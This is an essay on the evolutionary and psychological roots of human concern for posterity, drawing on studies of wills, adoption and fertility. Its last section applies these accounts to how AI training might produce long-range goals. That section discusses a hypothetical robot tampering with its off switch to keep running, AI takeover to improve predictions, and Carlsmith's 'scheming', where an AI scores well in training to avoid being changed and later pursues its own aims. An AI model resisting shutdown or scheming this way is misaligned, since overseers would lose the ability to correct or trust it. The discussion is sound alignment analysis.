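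Rife and colleagues collected their data during the COVID-19 pandemic, when death may already have been on many students' minds, which could have reduced the additional effect of a writing task. Still, their result fits the ordinary experience that writing about a subject makes related words come to mind more easily. Students who write about the dentist will probably think of "tooth" sooner, but they may not be more likely to book an appointment. For a reminder of death to increase concern for posterity, the thoughts it brings to mind must also create a need for protection, and people must meet that need by caring about later generations. Rife and colleagues tested only whether the thoughts come to mind, while Many Labs 4 looked for a protective response and didn't find one.

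None of these large replications measured the desire for children, gifts to future people or generativity, so their failures don't refute the posterity studies. But those studies used the same method, often with small samples, and depend on the same theory. Until a large preregistered study repeats them with the original outcome measures, they are weak evidence that thinking about death makes people care more about posterity. Wade-Benzoni's comparison between present and future beneficiaries would be the most useful to repeat, because it measures what people would give up for posterity.

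### What a reliable effect would show

Even if thinking about death reliably increased concern for posterity, both the mortality-avoidance account and the gene-propagation account could explain it. Under Hamilton's rule, a person who will probably die soon gives up less by helping relatives. Suppose a woman has food that would let her raise one more child, or that she could give to her sister's children, whose relatedness to her is one quarter. Normally, selection would favour the gift only if it led those children to have more than four extra offspring. But if she has only a one in ten chance of living long enough to use the food, she expects to give up only 0.1 of a child by giving it away, and the threshold falls to 0.4 extra offspring.

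A similar argument applies to having children of one's own. In *Death and the time of your life*, Pepper and Nettle (2013) describe a common prediction in behavioural ecology that people will have children earlier, at the expense of other investments, when the risk of dying is high. They cite evidence that women have their first child younger in places with higher death rates, and that births can rise after a sudden and conspicuous increase in local deaths. In *Environmental Contingency in Life History Strategies*, Griskevicius, Delton and colleagues (2011) found that signs of danger made people who grew up relatively poor want children sooner, while people from wealthier homes wanted to delay. The wealthier group's response resembles what Wisman and Goldenberg found in ambitious women, although they asked how many children people wanted rather than when.

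Some of the evidence for this evolutionary explanation has replicated poorly. Griskevicius and colleagues also reported that childhood poverty changed how thoughts of death affected people's choices about risk and delayed rewards. Pepper and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, couldn't reproduce this in any of three British experiments. According to PsyPost, a later study by Joe Gladstone and colleagues found much smaller effects than the original and none on impulsive choices. These replications tested choices about money, so they don't show whether danger changes the wish for children.

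The two accounts differ on which reminders of death should matter. A run of deaths in the neighbourhood is evidence that people there may have less time than they thought, and natural selection could have shaped a response to such evidence. Writing about what happens to a dead body gives people no new information about when they will die. An experiment could compare people who read that local death rates have risen with people who imagine dying peacefully at ninety. If the response evolved to deal with danger, the news about death rates should have a much stronger effect. If people are looking for a substitute for survival, imagining a peaceful death should also increase their concern for posterity.

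Research on adoption also helps separate the accounts. *Self-transcendence as a psychological parenthood motive*, a paper in the *European Journal of Social Psychology*, describes three studies of how reminders of death affect people's reasons for wanting children. In two of them, the reminder made participants more willing to adopt if they had read that upbringing shapes a child's personality, but generally not if they had read that genes do. When participants imagined that they could not have biological children, however, the reminder increased their general willingness to adopt regardless of which explanation they had read. In one of the studies, the effect of upbringing appeared even when the child was already 14. These responses make sense if people want some part of their character to continue, but not if they want only to pass on their genes. The result counts against the strong form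 of the gene-propagation account, but the weak form could still hold if parental love evolved because it usually benefited genetic children.

The view that people simply care about things that will outlast them can also explain a positive result. Anyone who makes a will has to think about death, and then thinks about the people who will be left. A reminder of death may work by directing attention to a time when one will be absent, with no fear involved. The usual control group can't rule this out, because it answers questions about dental pain, which don't direct attention to such a time. A better control group would imagine emigrating permanently and never hearing from anyone at home again. If that increased concern for the people left behind as much as thinking about death did, fear of dying would not be needed to explain the effect.

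Experiments like these, which rely on a few minutes of writing, can show at most that the fear of death strengthens a concern people already have, not how they came to have it. Finding no change wouldn't show that fear had played no part, because someone who has spent decades finding comfort in building something lasting may now care about it just as much when they aren't thinking about death. A more direct test of where the concern comes from would be to follow children as they first come to understand death and record whether they soon begin to care about what will outlast them.

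## Whether concern follows genes

People's choices about money and fertility show who benefits from their concern for posterity, and the two forms of the gene-propagation account differ on who that should be. In the strong form, people are trying to propagate their genes, so they should help others according to how closely related those others are to them and how many extra children the help will lead to. A sister past menopause and an adopted son would get nothing, unless they were likely to pass the help on to the giver's fertile relatives. A spouse would matter only as the other parent of one's children.

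In the weak form of this view, people inherited affections that used to benefit their genetic relatives. These affections respond to signs of kinship, such as years spent living together, so people would feel them for anyone who shows those signs. Parents could love an adopted child as much as a genetic one, and might care little for a genetic child they never see.

### Who inherits

Wills help show whether concern follows genes, because the dead can't receive favours in return. In 1987, Smith, Kish and Crawford examined the wills of 552 men and 448 women in Vancouver. About 92 per cent of the money went to spouses and relatives. People who shared half the dead person's genes received 46 per cent, those who shared a quarter received 8 per cent, and those who shared an eighth received less than 1 per cent. *Human Kin Investment as a Function of Genetic Relatedness and Lineage* (Webster, 2004)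 reports that Judge and Hrdy found the same basic pattern in more than 1,500 inheritances in Sacramento between 1890 and 1984.

Relatedness alone doesn't explain the Vancouver figures. Children received 38.6 per cent and siblings only 7.9 per cent, although both share half of a person's genes. A defender of the strong form can answer that the siblings of someone who has died of old age are usually too old to have more children. But Webster suggests other explanations, including custom and closer bonds with children than with siblings.

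Webster also asked 133 students to divide an imaginary lottery prize among their blood relatives. Close relatives received more than distant ones, but a relative's age made almost no difference. This fits poorly with the strong form, which predicts that people will favour relatives who can still have children. The instructions also ruled out gifts to step-parents and in-laws, so the study couldn't show whether students preferred genetic relatives to other people they loved.

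Webster found no reliable overall effect of relatedness in 74 real wills from 1954. Relatives in the direct line, such as children and grandchildren, tended to receive more if they were more closely related. Other relatives tended to receive less if they were more closely related, with an estimated 11.6 per cent for a sibling and 34.4 per cent for a more distant relative such as a niece or nephew. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, and 74 wills are too few to outweigh the larger collections of wills.

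*The last will* (Elinder, Engström and Erixson, 2021) uses far more data, covering the estates of all 146,657 adults who died in Sweden in 2002 and 2003 and left something of value. The table shows how people in different family situations divided their estates.

| Who the dead person had | Close family | Other relatives | Friends and other non-relatives | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the study | 82.8% | 13.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
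| No partner or children, but other relatives | – | 88.4% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| No relatives or partner | – | – | 60.6% | 39.4% |

People who had a partner or children left them 99 per cent of their estates and left only about 0.1 per cent to charity. Elinder and colleagues infer that a typical person is about 1,000 times more altruistic towards close family than towards everyone a charity might help. They assume that the satisfaction a person gets from a bequest is Σ αⱼ ln Bⱼ, where Bⱼ is the amount left to group j and αⱼ is how much the person cares about that group. Someone who maximises this sum will give each group a share of the estate equal to its α, so the researchers can infer the weights from the shares. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula implies that nobody would leave a group out entirely, whereas about 97 per cent of Swedes left nothing to charity. The figure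 of 1,000 is therefore better read as a summary of where the money went than as a measure of how much people care.

The results for childless couples count most against the strong form. People with a partner but no children left 97.2 per cent to the partner and 2.2 per cent to genetic relatives. Dyble, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inclusive fitness for in-laws*, argue that helping spouses and in-laws can be worthwhile because they can share a genetic interest in future children. This works for a young couple, but the average age at death in the Swedish data was 80. Elinder and colleagues suggest that generosity to partners may be a generally successful rule that misfires when a couple has no children together, which is the kind of explanation the weak form offers.

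Swedish law complicates the evidence, because only 24 per cent of the dead had made a will and default rules divided the other estates. But Elinder and colleagues found that people with wills divided their estates in much the same way. A surviving partner may also pass some of the money to the dead person's family, so the relatives may eventually receive more than 2.2 per cent.

Parents' treatment of their own children doesn't fit the strong form well either. A parent trying to spread their genes would leave little to a childless daughter of 55 and more to a son with a growing family. Netspar's *Of Love and Other Motives*, which uses records for the whole Dutch population from 2007 to 2021, finds that parents direct lifetime gifts towards less wealthy children but typically divide inheritances equally, regardless of differences between the children. Equal inheritances make more sense if parents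 love all their children or want to appear to.

### Legacies from people without children

People without relatives made up 2.1 per cent of the Swedish dead but gave half of all the money left to charity. They were also richer than average, which Elinder and colleagues take as a sign that people don't save only for the benefit of kin. That inference is shaky because people don't know when they will die, so they may save for their own old age and leave the remainder by accident. But those without relatives still had to choose who received their money, and they had no genetic reason to prefer a friend or a charity to anyone else.

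Bequests by childless people without partners give the genetic account some support. Those with nieces, nephews or other relatives left 88.4 per cent to them and just 3.9 per cent to charity. So kinship matters a great deal, but partners come before blood relatives, and people who have neither choose other beneficiaries.

None of this directly measures concern for the distant future. Hospices and nature reserves both count as charities, but a hospice may spend a gift within a year, while a reserve may last for centuries. Most heirs are alive when the will is written. Bequests can show whether concern for the next generation or two follows genes, but Ngo's examples were people who want to change the world over millennia.

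### Stepchildren and adopted children

Stepchildren and adopted children offer a more direct test, because parents can raise them without being genetically related to them. *Unequal bequests* (Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso, 2023) used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50, to examine how parents planned to divide their estates. Among parents with wills, 74 per cent of those with only genetic children planned to treat all the children equally, compared with 38 per cent of those who also had stepchildren.

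Parents who had lost touch with one of their genetic children were also less likely to plan equal shares. Only 47 per cent did, compared with 77 per cent of parents who were in contact with all their children. After adjusting for age, education, health and other differences between families, Francesconi and colleagues estimated that having stepchildren reduced the chance of an equal will by 29 percentage points and that having no contact with a genetic child reduced it by 25. They conclude that stepchildren and estranged genetic children face similar chances of inheriting, contrary to the idea that parents favour whoever carries their genes.

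The similarity is less clear when the same parents are followed over time. Gaining stepchildren reduced the chance of an equal will by 16 percentage points, while losing contact with a genetic child reduced it by 8. Errors in recording who had lost touch could make both figures too small, but the difference between them may reflect some preference for genetic children. The survey also didn't record how much each child would get, so an unequal will could in principle favour a stepchild. Among parents who had already died with a will, the gap between families with and without stepchildren was much smaller, at 4 to 11 points.

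Francesconi and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the stepchildren they studied were included in a stepparent's will. Stepchildren were 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to be included if the stepparent also had genetic children. Each year together raised their chances slightly, and ten or eleven years were enough to offset this disadvantage, though that doesn't mean stepparents then treat stepchildren like their own. Many stepchildren can also expect to inherit from another parent, which gives a stepparent a reason unrelated to genes to leave them less.

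Adopted children usually have no such parent to rely on. Francesconi and colleagues describe a study by Erixson and Ohlsson (2019) of Swedish estates from 2002 to 2004. In families with both biological and adopted children, the adopted children received less than half as much as their siblings. But this gap seems to have come from stepchildren whom the dead person had adopted. Children with two adoptive parents received no less than the biological children. If genes were what mattered, both groups of adopted children should have received less. Adoptive parents aren't typical, since they wanted a child enough to go through adoption, but under the strong form, people who want children want genetic copies.

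The findings about contact and shared years fit the weak form, in which affection follows signs of kinship. An older child can recognise a sibling by seeing their mother nurse the new baby, while a younger child has to rely on having grown up in the same home. *Going That Extra Mile*, a study of how far people travel to see their relatives, describes an intense debate over whether people favour close kin because they know about the relationship or because of other features of it. The two views differ little in what they predict for someone brought up by genetic parents, but they predict different feelings in someone who learns that a beloved brother was adopted.

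### The children people choose not to have

If people wanted above all to spread their genes, they would have as many children as they could successfully raise. In 2023, a commenter on Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, slightly more than the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. Many developed countries are below 2.1. Poverty doesn't explain the low numbers, because women with more education and better-paid careers tend to have fewer children.

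A defender of the strong form might reply that parents have fewer children to give each a better start. Suppose a couple has two children, who will each have two children of their own, making four grandchildren. With a third child, the couple would still have four grandchildren if their children had an average of 1.33 children each. So stopping at two is better for the couple's genes only if having a third child would reduce the average number of children each child has by more than a third. That might have been true in a famine, but it seems unlikely for a wealthy couple who can feed and educate three children.

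Sperm donation also suggests that men are not trying to spread their genes. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* claims that a man willing to travel can father hundreds of children through clinics or private arrangements. A man with two children who fathered another 200 would increase his number of offspring by 10,000 per cent. By comparison, the commenter notes, the genetic variants that let adults digest milk gave their carriers an advantage of about 5 per cent, and these are among the most strongly favoured variants known in human evolution. Only so many women want a donor, so not every man could have 200 more children, but if men were trying to spread their genes, they would compete for the opportunity and clinics could charge them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone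 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that sperm and egg banks pay their donors.

The weak form is consistent with all this, because motives such as a desire for sex or a fondness for children don't include a target number of offspring. But low fertility doesn't confirm the weak form, since people with the same motives might have had six children each if modern careers had been easier to combine with parenthood.

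Some people discussing Cannell's essay expected the decline to correct itself. If people who love having children have more of them, and if children inherit that love, it will become more common. Others thought that culture changes family size too quickly for this to matter. Selection may well produce later generations who want larger families, but that would not show what motivates people alive today.

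Fertility treatment shows that many people want children for their own sake, but not whether they want to pass on their own genes. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* observes that many people don't just want sex, but will go through IVF, which is expensive and involves no sex, to have a child. IVF with a couple's own eggs and sperm also gives them a pregnancy, a newborn and perhaps a family resemblance, so they may choose it for those reasons. Couples who turn to a donor show that these other things can be enough.

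### A child with different DNA

Soares uses thought experiments to separate a love of children from a wish to spread genes. He asks whether people care that their children have genomes at all, and whether parents would feel that almost everything of value had been lost if their children could move from biological bodies to silicon. He also imagines someone offering to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who wanted only genetic success would consider this about the best offer imaginable, but most people would be horrified.

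In another example, a visitor offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does its evolutionary job better, such as finding safe places with plenty of food. You might refuse because appreciating beauty attracts partners, so Soares adds that the visitor will keep you exactly as attractive as before. He expects you to refuse anyway, because you value the enjoyment itself. He grants that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase genetic success, since evolution would probably have made it already. This suggests that human motives served genes well in the past, but it doesn't mean that people want to spread their genes.

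If Anyone Builds It has a more detailed version, in which a new treatment replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The treatment prevents every illness and lengthens life without changing the person's character. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it and that, if it proved safe and cheap, almost everyone would eventually accept it. They think these parents would give up nothing they cared about, because the child they loved would still be there, whereas the strong form implies that the parents would have thrown away what they valued in their children.

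Nobody can run this experiment yet, so we can only predict how parents would react. The medical benefits also make their reactions harder to interpret, because a mother might reluctantly accept the treatment to keep her daughter healthy and still feel that something had been lost. Imagining a treatment that changed the DNA and nothing else would be more revealing. If parents were indifferent to it, genes would have no value to them apart from their effects, but if they mourned as they would for a dead child, that would be strong evidence for genetic motives.

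A father who doesn't mind what his son's cells contain might still mind if the son could never have children, or if the son's children no longer looked or behaved like anyone in the family. *If Anyone Builds It* allows that people may want to pass on some of their traits, and that a few may really care about their genes. But if the new machinery passed on traits such as the family nose and temper, only a parent who cared about the DNA itself would still object.

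Parental love that is fully satisfied by a child without the parent's genes, and that continues when the parent learns the facts, is better described as love of the child than as a drive to spread genes. A defender of the strong form could reply that it is still a drive to spread genes, but one that can't detect when they are missing, since no ancestor ever met a child without DNA. That reply turns the strong form into the weak one. Evolutionary psychologists had largely moved to the weak form by the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that people carry out many specific adaptations and don't pursue genetic fitness as a goal.

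### What human numbers show

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argues that we should instead judge evolution by its result. He scores humans more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species for the number of their genes in the world. In his view, evolution would have failed if people had become clever enough to stop reproducing and had died out. We might then expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species, such as cities built by early relatives of the elephant, but we don't. Cannell doesn't count it as a failure that many individuals use contraception or remain childless, as long as the species flourishes. He adds that some people do seem to have aimed at something like genetic success, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines.

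Critics replied that he had chosen the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. One critic, writing as TekhneMakre, described a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms everyone in the species. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 carry it. It reduces everyone's offspring by 10 per cent but gives carriers 5 per cent more than their neighbours. If each person would otherwise have left one child, the next generation will contain 810 non-carriers and about 95 carriers. The gene now has fewer copies, but its share has risen from 10 to about 10.4 per cent. If this continues, the gene will take over a shrinking population and may drive it to extinction.

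Another participant objected that relative frequency can't be the right measure, because a gene that reduced a species from a million members to ten, all of them carriers, would get a perfect score. Cannell's critics held that evolution isn't directed at avoiding extinction, so such a gene need not count as a failure. Cannell argued that selection works on groups and whole species as well as on individuals, and that harmful genes of this kind face counter-pressures, such as the defences organisms have evolved against parasitic DNA. TekhneMakre replied that most selection takes place between genes within a species, and that anyone can make a search look successful by choosing its target after seeing the result.

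The critics have the better argument about what selection mainly rewards. Cannell answered that his case doesn't depend on the exact measure, because humans have not failed by any reasonable one. But how well the species has done so far doesn't show what people wanted. They could have multiplied because they wanted descendants, or because they wanted food, sex and safety and got better at obtaining them. Cannell says that evolution didn't make humans aim only at genetic fitness, so he isn't defending the strong form.

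How we should describe concern for posterity depends on how we measure evolutionary success. Cannell counts human genes, so someone who prevents human extinction does exactly what evolution selects for, and concern for all future people looks like an evolutionary success. His critics measure relative frequency instead. Preventing extinction is not what evolution selects for by that measure, so the same concern looks like a by-product.

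### Where the accounts differ

The table compares what the accounts predict in four cases. The gene column gives the strong form because the weak form predicts much the same as ordinary attachment in these cases. "Untested" means only that no study discussed so far tests the prediction.

Offering people an indefinite lifespan would be especially informative, because they would no longer need a substitute for survival. But they would also have a selfish reason to care about the year 2500, since they might be alive then. To make the test fair, researchers would need to ask about future people whose lives could never affect theirs, such as the inhabitants of a distant settlement.

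| Case | Gene propagation (strong form) | Mortality avoidance | Ordinary attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childless people | Favour blood relatives over partners. **Tested:** contradicted by Swedish estates | Put more into works, reputation or groups than parents do. **Untested** | Favour those they love, related or not. **Tested:** fits bequests to partners and friends |
| Adoptive parents | Give adopted children less than genetic ones. **Tested:** contradicted where the child has two adoptive parents | Value the child as someone who will carry on their character. **Partly tested:** death reminders increased willingness to adopt in some conditions | Care as much after raising the child. **Tested:** fits equal bequests to children with two adoptive parents |
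| Strangers in the far future | Show no concern. **Partly tested:** many people claim concern in surveys | Care most about strangers who will remember or continue something of theirs. **Untested** | Care more if devoted to things that last for centuries. **Untested** |
| Person offered an indefinite lifespan | Have more children and give less to relatives. **Untested** | Lose much of their concern for posterity. **Untested** | Keep caring about the same people and things. **Untested** |

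## What an AI trained to plan would learn under each account

Developers often train an AI to plan by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the AI so that later attempts score higher. An episode is the stretch of activity being scored, such as a game of chess or a simulated year of running a shop. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses how an AI could acquire "beyond-episode goals", which concern what happens after the episode ends.

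If evolution never rewarded anyone for effects as far ahead as the year 2500, then caring about that year is a human example of a beyond-episode goal. The accounts of why people care about posterity differ on whether evolution rewarded such distant effects and on what motive people started from, so they lead to different expectations about AI.

### A robot with 100 steps

Suppose developers train a robot to look after a simulated garden. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the robot earns a point for each step the garden is green. The garden stays green as long as the robot waters it, and the robot's charger works only while the garden is green. If the robot falls into a ravine, it is destroyed and the episode ends early. The robot has no clock and doesn't know that episodes end.

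Training could produce robots with different learned goals. A "scorer" has the goal of getting as many points as possible in the current episode. A "survivor" has the goal of continuing to operate. A "gardener" has the goal that the garden be green at all times, including after the robot stops existing.

All three robots would behave identically in training. Suppose a path beside the ravine carries a 1 per cent chance of destruction at each step. A robot that always used it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting the whole episode and would earn about 63 points on average, instead of 100. The scorer avoids the path because it would lose points, the survivor because it would stop operating, and the gardener because nobody else would water the garden. Each earns 100 points, so developers can't tell from the scores which robot they have.

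The robot could also spend ten steps digging a channel from a stream. The garden would turn brown during the work but then stay green for 1,000 steps without watering. None of the robots digs the channel in training. They predict that they will keep watering, so digging would only make the garden brown for ten steps.

Now suppose that at step 90 the robot learns that it will stop at step 100 whatever it does. It has enough charge for the last ten steps. The scorer keeps watering, because that earns ten more points and digging would earn none. The gardener digs, because giving up ten green steps now produces 1,000 later. The survivor has no reason to prefer either, since it will run for ten more steps in both cases.

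The survivor's behaviour changes if it has any chance of continuing. Suppose the robot learns instead that spending its last ten steps tampering with the off switch has a 1 per cent chance of letting it run for another 10,000 steps, with the garden green throughout. The table gives the expected result of each action by each robot's own measure.

| Learned goal | Water | Dig the channel | Tamper with the switch | Choice |
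|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in this episode | 10 | 0 | 0 | Water |
| Further steps in operation | 10 | 10 | 110 | Tamper |
| Further steps with a green garden | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | Dig |

Rohin Shah, commenting on Ngo's draft, suggested that how an agent "generalises" should mean only what it does in unfamiliar situations, without implying that it does the right thing. All these robots generalise in that sense, and their training didn't determine how.

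Human behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that some people who try to pass on their genes as much as possible may really want to beat their rivals. If children without DNA became common, these people might compete to have the most of them.

On the strong form of the gene-propagation account, people resemble an AI that tries to maximize its score over a very long episode. On the mortality-avoidance account, people at first wanted to survive, and later developed something close to concern for the future for its own sake. If attachment and culture explain concern for posterity, people had that concern for its own sake once they learned to care about things that could outlast them.

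### If selection rewarded long-range effects

Selection can reward a grandmother's help even if the benefit comes after her death. In the robot example's terms, her life is shorter than the episode, and her concern for her grandchildren stays within the episode. If selection had also rewarded effects five centuries ahead, concern for the year 2500 would match selection's objective, so it would not be a precedent for a goal extending beyond what training rewarded.

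On this account, an AI's goals should extend about as far into the future as the outcomes it was scored on in training. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, fits this expectation. In the comments on Ngo's draft, Ben Garfinkel observed that it is useful to think of AlphaGo as trying to win its current game, but not as having goals beyond that game. However, AlphaGo is a weak test because it has no concept of next week, so it could hardly have wanted anything to happen then. A better test would use an AI that understands the long-term future but was trained only on short tasks.

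Daniel Kokotajlo considered how episode length might affect AIs that evolve to make accurate predictions. At first, the most successful might walk into a dark hole, where nothing unexpected happens. Given enough time and selection, he thought they would collect resources and take over the world to make it more predictable. He expected something in between with episodes of intermediate length. Ngo replied that it isn't enough to show that taking over the world would improve predictions. One also has to show that an AI trained where no takeover was possible would learn motives that later lead to one. It might instead learn to want to understand the world, for example, which Ngo thought would give it no incentive to control anything.

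Developers can also misjudge how long their episodes are. Carlsmith defines an episode as roughly the period over which training actively pushes a model to improve results, which may differ from what developers normally call an episode. Suppose the garden no longer resets after 100 steps, and planting a hedge loses the robot one point now but prevents two points of frost damage in every later episode. If developers keep whichever version of the robot has the highest total over 20 episodes, planting the hedge in the first episode adds 37 points to that total. Selection now rewards effects up to 2,000 steps ahead, even though each score still covers 100 steps.

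Selection between AI models may last even longer. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* compares evolution to the AI research industry and the wider technology economy, rather than to the training of a single model. Companies build on models that succeed and abandon others, so an AI could face selection over years even if each training task took minutes.

But this selection need not favour AIs that want to survive or spread. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and advanced AI, points out that people with foresight choose which AIs to keep, and may choose docile and obedient ones even in a ruthless market. It accepts that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. Selection would then reward them for spreading, as it does wild animals, and their goals could reach further as they spread.

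The reassuring argument that short training produces short-range goals applies only to the strong form of the gene-propagation account. Selection probably never rewarded concern for people centuries ahead. On the weak form, people have many separate motives. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives wanting a hot meal or a sharper axe as examples.

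An AI might similarly acquire several drives that raise its score, and how far into the future each one extends would depend on what it is a drive for. A person's desire for a meal ends once they have eaten, for example, while their fondness for a child continues when the child is out of sight. The supplement predicts that training on hard problems will make AIs persistent, and gives OpenAI's o1 model as an early example. But persistence doesn't require a long-range goal, since a program may try fifty ways around an obstacle and have no goal left once the task is finished.

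### If the concern grew out of avoiding death

On the mortality-avoidance account, human goals changed twice, first from escaping particular dangers to living indefinitely, and then to protecting things that would outlast the person. The survivor robot has made only the first change. Its training scored it for avoiding destruction within 100 steps, but it will tamper with a switch so that it is still running at step 10,000. Surviving to step 10,000 is already a beyond-episode goal, so an AI could resist being switched off without caring what happens after it stops.

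Foresight can't produce even this first change without an earlier drive. In the same discussion of Ngo's draft, Garfinkel pointed out that people who try to predict the world in ten years usually have preferences about it. But a program can extrapolate the price of solar panels ten years ahead without having any preferences. A forecast of its own end can matter to the robot only if it already wants to keep operating.

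Training may not give a robot a general desire to stay in operation. It could avoid destruction just by learning to keep away from ravines and return to its charger when the battery is low. News of a scheduled shutdown would then have no effect on it, because it would see no ravine and its battery would be full. There is a similar dispute about whether humans have one fear of death or many separate fears. The case for a survival drive is also weaker for an AI whose behaviour in training never affects whether it keeps running, since its scores don't directly reward staying in operation.

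The second change is harder to explain. An agent that cares only about avoiding death may not care about anything after its end. The survivor didn't care whether the garden lived for another 1,000 steps, and a person who wanted only to avoid death would have no more reason to care about the year 2500. The fear of death can lead people to care about posterity only if they accept substitutes for survival, and it is unclear why an AI would accept them.

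The AI might have a broad idea of what counts as itself. If the robot wants "a robot like this one" to keep operating, it might use its last ten steps to copy itself to another machine. It would then have a reason to care whether that machine had power a thousand steps later. An exact copy is a much closer substitute than a child or a book, so software might accept a substitute more easily than people do. But the robot would care about the later world only as a place where copies could run, and it still wouldn't mind if the garden died.

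Carlsmith considers AIs that value their own survival even if their other values change. Such an AI might cooperate with training that altered most of its goals, as long as something it counted as itself survived. He lists this among several alternative reasons an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, but considers a number of them more speculative or dependent on much more specific goals.

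Terror management theorists instead explain substitution as a way for people to relieve anxiety. A robot might have an internal danger signal that rises when it predicts its own destruction and falls when its battery is full. On learning that it will stop at step 100, it might sit beside the charger until the end because this lowers the signal. That would be a substitute for survival, but it would do nothing for the garden. People's cultures taught them to find comfort in children, works and nations, and an AI would need to learn something similar.

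If the second change doesn't follow from the first, a survivor that was completely certain it would be stopped would have no reason to interfere with the switch or with anything that happens afterwards. In practice an intelligent agent would rarely be that certain. The survivor has nothing else to do with its last ten steps, so even a one-in-a-million chance of running longer would be enough to make it try.

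### Whether a fear of death keeps its aim

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa has claimed that people's fear of death is much more robust than their desire to maximise reproductive fitness. He argues that this is because predators and human enemies tried to kill ancestral humans, while no animal had the goal of tricking them into not reproducing. Developers can do something similar to AIs through adversarial training, in which an opponent searches for situations where the AI fails and training then corrects the failures.

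For the robot, this could mean other robots that try to push it into the ravine. If Kwa is right, practicing against them would make it avoid destruction more reliably in new situations. This would be useful if developers wanted the robot to protect itself, but it could also strengthen a survival goal they didn't want. To make the robot's care for the garden robust, they would need opponents that try to trick it into letting the garden die.

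One reply was that ancestral humans did face ideas that could divert them from reproducing, such as a doctrine of celibacy, and that spread from person to person rather than from parent to child. Exposure to these ideas did not make people robustly want to maximise their fitness, so adversarial training might also be too weak to prepare AIs for the opponents and changes they later meet.

The same critic doubted that the fear of death is so robust. Because of speculations in physics and philosophy, the critic had come to believe that many copies of everyone exist and that a death only reduces their number, and had become much less afraid of death as a result. The critic suggested that the fear may seem robust in other people only because they haven't followed these arguments. A commenter asked whether the critic was now any less likely to jump out of the way of a car or get screened for heart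 disease. On this view, the important question for AI is how the habit of avoiding death extends to new situations, whatever feeling goes with it.

The screening test is the more informative of the two because only someone who understands illness will get checked for a disease that doesn't hurt yet, whereas even an animal can jump away from a car. If people reliably get screened, their avoidance of death has extended well beyond the dangers their ancestors could see.

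This kind of robustness makes the mortality-avoidance account harder to defend, though, because that account derives concern for posterity from the fear of death. A robust goal keeps its original aim in unfamiliar circumstances, so someone with a robust wish not to die should keep pursuing actual survival rather than settle for a book or a university. Kwa's claim would still help to explain an AI that resisted shutdown.

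### If attachment or culture produced it

On the attachment account, an AI could come to care about the distant future without ever having cared about its own survival. A robot that has learned to want a green garden may have no time limit in its goal, like Scheffler's lover of a village choir, because every garden in training needed water now and none required the robot to consider what would happen after step 100. But training could just as easily have produced a robot that cares only about its score through step 100, so the human case shows only that goals without a time limit are possible.

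If culture explains why human concern extends so far into the future, then how far an AI's concern extends will depend on the ideas it absorbs. Developers first train large language models to predict text, most of it written by people. That text includes wills, epics, arguments about future generations and stories of machines that refuse to be switched off. A model can learn to continue these texts without adopting the aims in them, so something else has to turn the ideas into motives.

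Approval could produce a beyond-episode goal even when episodes are very short, much as praise might lead a child to care about distant people. Suppose human raters compare pairs of answers and prefer those that consider people born in the next century. Each episode is a single answer, and the rating arrives a few minutes later. A model could earn the same ratings by learning to mention future people when the subject comes up, or by coming to care about them whenever it acts. If it came to care about them, it would have a beyond-episode goal, even though nobody had scored an effect on the next century.

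On this account, a model can acquire long-range goals without being rewarded for long-range effects, so short training tasks offer less protection against such goals. But developers would also have more influence over what the model learns. Human culture contains many examples of responsibilities with a clear end. A locum doctor looks after patients for a month and then hands them back, and a referee's authority ends with the match. A model that learned its role from these examples might do long-range work for someone else without acquiring long-range goals of its own.

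Developers could test this by giving two copies of the same model different reading and then training both on the same short tasks. One copy could read mostly about founders who built things to last forever, and the other about people who do a job well and then leave. If only the first copy dug the channel when it learned that it was about to stop, the ideas in its reading would have made the difference. If both did, the cause would more likely be the tasks or the training method.

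### How training could create or remove a long-range goal

Carlsmith is mainly concerned about "scheming", in which an AI performs well in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later. He thinks an AI could acquire the goals that motivate scheming in two ways.

A suitable goal might arise naturally because it already leads to good enough scores. The gardener's care for the garden, for example, earned it 100 points before it knew anything about episodes. Carlsmith thinks this could happen before or after an AI understands how developers are training it, and is more likely if they try to make it plan over long periods.

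Training might also push an AI towards a long-range goal once the AI understands how training works. Suppose a robot gardener works out that developers alter robots with low scores. It might then water the garden until step 100 in every episode so that nobody changes its goal, and dig channels only after training ends. Many other long-range goals would give a robot the same reason to score well. Carlsmith therefore suggests that training may most easily improve a model's performance by shifting its motives towards such a goal.

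He isn't sure that training could make this change. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts the numbers inside a model by small amounts in whatever direction improves its score. It could turn a scorer into a schemer only if each small change improved the score. But a robot that has begun to care a little about the distant future may score no better than before if it hasn't yet worked out why this gives it a reason to score well.

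Before an AI understands its training, a long-range goal can also lower its score. Suppose developers tell the robot about the stop but not how they use its scores. The gardener digs the channel from step 90 and finishes with 90 points, while the scorer finishes with 100. Training would then favour the scorer and weaken whatever made the gardener dig. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase this pressure through adversarial training and reduce the risk by using shorter tasks.

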